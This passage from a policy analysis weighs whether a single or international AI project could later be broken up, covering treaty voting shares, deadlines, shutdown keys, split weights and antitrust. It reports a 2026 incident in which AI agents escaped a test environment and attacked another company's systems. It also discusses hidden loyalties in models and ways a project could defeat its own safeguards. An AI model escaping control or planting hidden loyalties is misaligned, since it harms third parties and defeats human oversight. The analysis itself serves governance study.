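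Cotton-Barratt deliberately sets out only the worries about a single project, because he thinks people who want power already have plenty of reasons to look at the benefits. He compares it to the One Ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts people who mean to use it well. He argues that people behave decently partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't. Someone with enough power no longer feels this pressure, and hears less criticism because others are afraid to give it. Such a position also attracts people who want power.

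If he is right, a project's founders could sincerely intend to give up their monopoly but later change their minds once they had it. There is no way to test this for AI, though the United States kept its promise to renegotiate its control of Intelsat.

Cotton-Barratt thinks even three projects would be much safer than one. They would compete to sell AI to everyone else, so their customers could demand proof that the models had no secret loyalties, though the three might still collude. He also doubts that licensing a single project's models to many companies would solve the problem, since somebody would control the licenses.

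MacAskill tentatively favors an international project with at least a short-term monopoly. Such a project could slow down at dangerous moments without the risk of a competitor overtaking it, and he thinks even a pause of a few months could be very valuable. It could also delay or ban the most dangerous uses of AI. He prefers a coalition of democracies to a project run by one country because each member would fear the others and insist on limits. His main doubts are that a coalition might be slow and make bad decisions, that nobody has tried anything quite like it, and that well-regulated private companies would concentrate power less.

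MacAskill and the others disagree less than it seems. All of them fear that one person or country will end up in control, and MacAskill argues for the coalition largely because it makes this less likely than an American government project would. But the coalition's monopoly would be temporary only if somebody could end it. The draft treaty contains safeguards, including a deadline for renegotiation, but the United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could block any new terms. It gave up a similar position in Intelsat when it still needed foreign ground stations and radio frequencies. The chip-making countries might have similar leverage at the start of an AI project but lose it by the time the monopoly was supposed to end.

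### Racing can also close off options

Keeping several developers doesn't guarantee that anyone will be able to change course later. Developers in a race have a reason to cut back on safety work, and a model that escaped their control might be harder to deal with than a monopoly. One developer might also get so far ahead that the others no longer mattered, leaving a single project without the safeguards that governments could have negotiated.

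In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing them, and hundreds attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the incident as the first verifiable case of a major developer losing control of its own model during a structured test. OpenAI paused some of its training afterward. The incident strengthens the argument for slowing down, although it doesn't show that racing caused the failure.

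Competitors could agree to slow down together, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that September. But a court could treat such an agreement as a conspiracy to restrict output under American antitrust law, which helped to break up Standard Oil. The law could therefore make it harder to slow AI without a monopoly, whereas a single project could slow down without any agreement.

Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust exemption. Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few allied companies writing the rules. An OpenAI lobbyist said the company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for a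 waiver.

Discussing safety is different from agreeing to slow down. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 policy statement lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, but doesn't settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has offered to meet with any developer that has a specific concern.

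Congress could remove the legal obstacle without creating a single project, by passing an exemption or limiting how fast every company may proceed. Hadshar and Davidson mention a central body that would have to approve the training of significantly more capable models. The racing argument is therefore strongest if Congress won't act or if such rules would fail in practice. The argument also applies to competition with China, which an American project would not end and might intensify.

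### Which premises carry the argument?

The argument that a consolidated AI project would be harder to undo depends on who owns the project and how capable its AI is, and either can change without the other.

With AI like that of 2026, a single private developer would probably be no harder to break up than AT&T was, if the government wanted to do it. The developer would need its staff and a steady supply of foreign chips, and its weights would be easier to share out than a telephone network. Slow courts would be the main difficulty. Even with AI at this level, a national project would be harder to undo than any of the private monopolies, mostly because the state would own it.

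An AI project would differ even more from the older monopolies if AI could do nearly all of its research and operations under a small human staff. Outsiders would find it harder to judge what the project could do, and nine years or even two would be far too long for a breakup. The project would still need chips, electricity and some people, so a government could still shut down or seize a private one, though a court might not be able to divide it. Undoing a national project would depend on whether Congress and the voters could still remove the officials who ran it.

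At a later stage, a project's AI might be able to build its own chips, defend its own data centers and prevent anyone else from developing a competing system. Forethought considers it possible that the first project to build AGI would reach this stage quickly and become, in effect, a world government that no one could force to give up power. To do so, the project would have to sustain very fast progress for long enough. If competitors caught up within months, or if building factories and power plants took years however capable the AI was, the project would remain exposed to outside pressure.

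Consolidation could bring that last stage closer. It would give one project more chips, and MacAskill wants his coalition to pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. He accepts that AGI would arrive sooner in exchange for more control over when to stop. The project would stay reversible only if its members stopped while the other countries, the chip suppliers and the remaining staff could still make them share power.

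## Can a consolidated AI project be designed so that it can be undone?

The founders of an AI project could write the means of ending its monopoly into its rules before it had much power. People who favor a single project, and some who fear one, have suggested deadlines, shared control of the computers, limits on what the project may sell, and more than one supplier. Most of these ideas have a counterpart in the history of Intelsat, the Bell System or the atomic energy program. But the rules would have to hold later, when the project might be far stronger than when the founders agreed to them.

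### A deadline for new terms

MacAskill's draft treaty, published by Forethought, would create only an interim arrangement. The members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years after AGI was developed or by 2045, whichever came first. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived.

The model is Intelsat's interim agreement, which Europe accepted because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. With AI, the lead might grow. According to Forethought's paper on world government, the leading project would gain more power over the rest of the world if AI improved faster, if the rapid progress lasted longer, and if the project needed less from outsiders. Suppose that after AGI the resources of the country in charge doubled every year, while those of the other members doubled every two years. By the deadline, the first would have grown 32-fold and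 the others less than sixfold. The smaller members would then bargain from a much weaker position than when they joined.

The five-year period might also start too late if it begins at AGI. MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Read literally, that includes manual work, so AI could take over the project's research, and end most of its dependence on human staff, years before the period began. An earlier trigger, such as AI doing most of the research without supervision, would start negotiations while the members still had more to bargain with.

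The draft has no fallback if the talks fail. Intelsat's interim agreement had none either, so American control would have continued if its talks had failed. A good fallback would leave the dominant member worse off if there were no deal. For example, the ban on training outside the project could lapse, much as the East India Company's charter lapsed unless Parliament renewed it. But this would end only a legal privilege. The project would still have its weights and chips, and members that had trained no frontier models for years would need time to catch up. Ending the ban suddenly could also restart the race that the project was supposed to prevent.

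Even a firm deadline might not bind the United States. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) points out that Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, leaving the other countries no remedy in American courts. He also notes that Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing during the Second World War to keep cooperating on atomic energy afterward unless both sides ended the arrangement. Congress cut Britain off in 1946 anyway. A treaty ratified by the Senate would have given Britain somewhat more protection. But the United States no longer needed British help to make bombs, whereas it still needed foreign ground stations when it renegotiated Intelsat.

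MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote the proposal. In a footnote to a forum copy, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, he says he now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will produce a milder acceleration, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. If he is right, a five-year deadline would be more workable because the leader would be less likely to pull far ahead of everyone else. There would also be less need for the monopoly.

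### Who could outvote whom?

Under Forethought's draft treaty, the United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders would together hold 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to all countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. Other members could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Companies could also buy part of that 23 percent, which would give them a share of the profits but no votes.

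The draft does not settle whether votes that companies can't use still count toward the total. This turns out to matter a great deal.

| Type of decision | Support required | Could the US pass it alone? | Who could block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | More than half the votes | Yes | Only the US |
| Major, if all equity counts | Two-thirds of the votes | No, it needs almost 15 more points | The US, or others with more than a third of the votes |
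| Major, if companies own the 23 percent and it doesn't count | Two-thirds of the remaining votes | Yes, with 67.5 percent | Only the US |
| Major, if all equity counts and founders also vote by country | Two-thirds of the votes and six of nine founders | No | The US, any four founders, or others with more than a third of the votes |

If all equity counts, the United States and the other eight founders together have 67 percent, just enough for a major decision. The rest of the world's 33 percent falls slightly short of a blocking share. If company equity doesn't count, the United States could reach two-thirds without any other country. It could also do so on the first day, before anyone had bought the 23 percent. If the equity reserved for countries in good standing carried no votes either, companies would have to buy only 12 percent of the project to give the United States a two-thirds majority.

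Requiring six founders to agree would prevent this. MacAskill's summary of the proposal includes that condition, but the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. Anyone turning the draft into a real agreement would need to add the condition and specify which equity counts.

The draft also classifies enforcement of the project's agreements as a major decision, so the United States could block any attempt to enforce them against itself. The draft's list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model or release its weights, but not the budget or whether to pause training. The United States could decide the last two alone, unless the project's safety policy, which also needs a two-thirds vote, covered them.

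These rules mostly let members stop the project from doing something new. Undoing its monopoly means changing the existing arrangement, which the United States could veto. Intelsat's 1973 treaty prevented such a veto by letting all but three of the governors on its board approve a major decision, however many votes those three held. An AI treaty could similarly let the founders end the ban on outside training if all but one agreed. The United States might refuse to join on those terms. MacAskill chose 52 percent partly because he assumed it would not accept less influence.

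### Shared switches and split weights

Physical controls could give the smaller founders power they lack in a vote. MacAskill would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all founding members would have access to shutdown switches, in case the United States tried to seize the data centers after the project had built AGI. The proposal leaves open whether one leader could trigger a shutdown alone.

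Bostrom describes a more precise arrangement, in which each participating country would use its own cryptographic key to send signed messages to the data centers at regular intervals. The data centers would keep running only while they received enough messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to stop the machines. The Atomic Energy Commission worked under a simpler rule of this kind and could build weapons only while the president renewed his consent each year.

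A shutdown system could fail in several ways:

- The host country could remove the switches or alter the hardware that checks the messages.
- The project could copy its weights to a data center without switches before anyone noticed.
- Hackers could steal the keys, or block the messages and cause a shutdown that nobody wanted.
- Members might come to rely on the models for hospitals and armies, so that a threat to turn them off was no longer believable.

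The forum copy, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, concedes that the US government might not accept the switches at all. It suggests a milder version, credited to Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own. But if the founders owned chips in proportion to their equity, the eight smaller founders would together own only about 22 percent.

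MacAskill also proposes encrypting the model weights and giving each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless six of the nine agreed. One method is Shamir's secret sharing. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder knows one point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the secret. One holder alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. A six-person version uses a curve that takes six points to determine. The founders would probably split the short key that decrypts the weights, since the weights are enormous.

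Unlike the voting rules, this would let six of the eight smaller founders unlock the model without American permission and, if each had kept a copy of the encrypted file, run it in the data centers outside the United States. They would then have both a working model and the chips to run it, which is close to what a successor company would need in a breakup.

But encryption protects stored weights much better than weights in use. Chips have to work with decrypted weights, and unless the hardware hid them, the data center's operators could copy them. Training also produces the weights in unencrypted form. MacAskill proposes this safeguard only if it is technically feasible. Like the switches, it appears in his proposal but not in the draft treaty.

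### One trainer, many sellers

A project might be easier to restrain if its role were narrow. In Forethought's note on a single Western project, Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting it to pre-training and safety testing. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. They also consider restricting the project's right to make money, buy advertisements, invest in media companies or lobby politicians.

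This resembles William Baxter's quarantine for the Bell System, which left the regional telephone companies with no long-distance or manufacturing business to favor. An AI project with no products to sell would likewise have less reason to give other companies poor access. These other companies would also employ people who knew the models well and could complain if the project withheld something. Some of them might be ready to do their own pre-training if the monopoly ended, as MCI was ready to carry long-distance calls.

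The quarantine would be harder to enforce in AI. A regional telephone company could not have secretly run a long-distance business because it would have needed customers, but an AI project could use its models internally without selling anything. It would probably need AI research agents to build the next model, and some of those agents might also be good at hacking or political strategy. Meanwhile, the companies would have only models close to the best.

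The Bell limits also weakened over time. The regional companies kept asking Judge Greene for exceptions, and in 1996 Congress let them apply to offer long-distance service. An AI project's managers could make similar requests, arguing that only they understood a new model well enough to sell it safely. A judge or regulator without independent experts would have trouble telling whether this was true.

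### Several suppliers

Intelsat owned its satellite system but hired outside companies to develop the technology. According to Forethought's history, members could get contracts in proportion to their investment, provided the price and quality were competitive. Members also had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, so they could learn about satellites from the monopoly itself.

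The draft AI treaty keeps the contracting but not the free access. The project would own all the resulting intellectual property, including the models, and passing it to a private company would be a major decision that the United States could block. The project could also hire just one developer, which might then become the only organization in the coalition that knew how to train a frontier model and would be hard to replace. Hiring two would cost more and create more opportunities for theft, but it would leave two experienced organizations if the members later ended the monopoly. The companies that ran the government's atomic plants gained experience in the same way before they could own reactors.

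Governments could also avoid relying on one supplier for the systems they use. Forethought's coup report recommends buying military AI from several independent providers, so that no single provider could subvert enough of it to seize power. But this works only if the providers use AI from different developers. If they all built their systems on one project's model, a hidden loyalty in that model could spread to all of them. A consolidated project would therefore largely defeat this safeguard, however many companies had contracts. The report also suggests giving autonomous weapons off-switches that don't depend on the AI's own judgment, which would still help if every system shared a flaw.

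Sharing access to the project's AI could help outsiders keep up with it. The report proposes making the AI's political and strategic abilities widely available, while giving its hacking abilities first to people who secure critical computer systems. Several parts of government would oversee its military abilities. If a capability was too dangerous to release publicly, auditors, employees and legislators from all the major parties could have some access to it or monitor its use. This would help them judge whether a breakup was needed and how to carry it out.

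Rules on access to the model would also have to cover computing power. If a congressional committee could run a hundred copies and the project's director could run a million, the director would have an enormous advantage, even though both had access to the same model.

### Widely held shares

Bostrom would keep AI development in private companies and let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. He calls this open global investment and regards the industry of mid-2025 as a partial version of it. His proposal allows for one leading company or several, and he takes no position on which is better. Governments would still regulate the companies but promise not to nationalize them.

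Bostrom hopes that foreign investors would feel less need to build a rival project if they had a share of the profits and some say in the company's decisions. Because the company would be independent, either it or the host government could veto a dangerous step, whereas in a national project only the government would have to agree.

He thinks American property law might protect foreign investors better than a treaty, since the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property. The company could add protection by keeping data centers and other assets in several countries. These protections would not necessarily prevent a breakup, because shareholders could receive stakes in the successor companies, as Standard Oil's shareholders did.

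But the model could make a monopoly harder to undo in other ways. Bostrom wants influential people to own shares so that they will defend the company against confiscation, but owning shares would also give them a reason to defend it against new competitors. Many of Intelsat's members were in this position, since they owned part of it and also decided whether its rivals could enter their countries. In the version with one leading company, governments might also hold back its competitors and waive antitrust enforcement, which would remove one of the main legal tools for breaking it up.

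Wide ownership also doesn't guarantee wide control. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares have one vote each, and shares for founders and other key parties can have 1,000. If 1 percent of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, that 1 percent would carry about 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom gives the numbers only as an illustration and says that both profits and votes should ideally be widely spread. One commenter on his paper objected that executives can use a company's AI to gain political influence that ordinary shareholders don't get. Bostrom replied that government officials and the heads of nonprofits abuse their positions too.

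### Could the project ignore its own rules?

In Forethought's note, Hadshar and Davidson doubt that safeguards inside a single project can replace competition. They argue that sharing access would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and therefore easier to reverse. They ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it became very powerful, and say they have seen no plan that comes close to solving this problem.

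The table applies their question to each safeguard.

| Safeguard | How one party might defeat it |
|---|---|
| Deadline for new terms | The US refuses every new proposal |
| Two-thirds votes | Congress overrides the treaty |
| Shutdown keys | The host country bypasses them |
| Split weights | A data center operator copies a running model |
| Limits on the project's business | The government that set them repeals them |
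| Several providers | The only developer puts a hidden loyalty in the model they all use |
| Widely held shares | Founders outvote the other shareholders |
| Competing developers | The government merges them or shuts them down |

The last row shows that competition also depends partly on policy. Antitrust officials can allow mergers, and a government can nationalize an industry. But to end competition, somebody has to gain control of several organizations, each with its own managers, staff and computers. A single project's leaders could stop sharing access by changing their own policy, unless something outside the project prevented them.

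Forethought's coup report, which Davidson co-wrote, accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards but argues that removing some would require more than one party's consent. A government can't rewrite the terms under which a private company supplies its AI, for example, and the company can't abolish government oversight. Officials or directors who would lose influence if a safeguard disappeared also have a reason to defend it. Safeguards that cause little delay or inconvenience are harder to remove because a leader has fewer excuses for removing them. Some leaders might never plan to seize power unless an easy opportunity came along.

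This reply is strongest when the developer and the government are separate. A private company under contract can refuse a government order, and the government can investigate the company. If the government owns the project, the same officials may be on both sides of the contract. Congress and the courts could still object, but the developer would no longer be independent. The report therefore favors a public-private partnership over nationalization, and calls for courts, legislative committees and ideally allied countries to oversee any central project.

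The coup report is also mainly about stopping a leader from taking power, which is a different problem from ending a monopoly. A leader planning a coup has to act, which may give other people a chance to refuse, but one who wants to keep a monopoly may only have to reject new terms and wait. Shutdown keys that need regular renewal prevent the leader from simply waiting, as would a training ban that expired or a budget that legislators had to approve every year. With these safeguards, the project's opponents could weaken its monopoly by withholding their consent, without persuading its leaders to give anything up.
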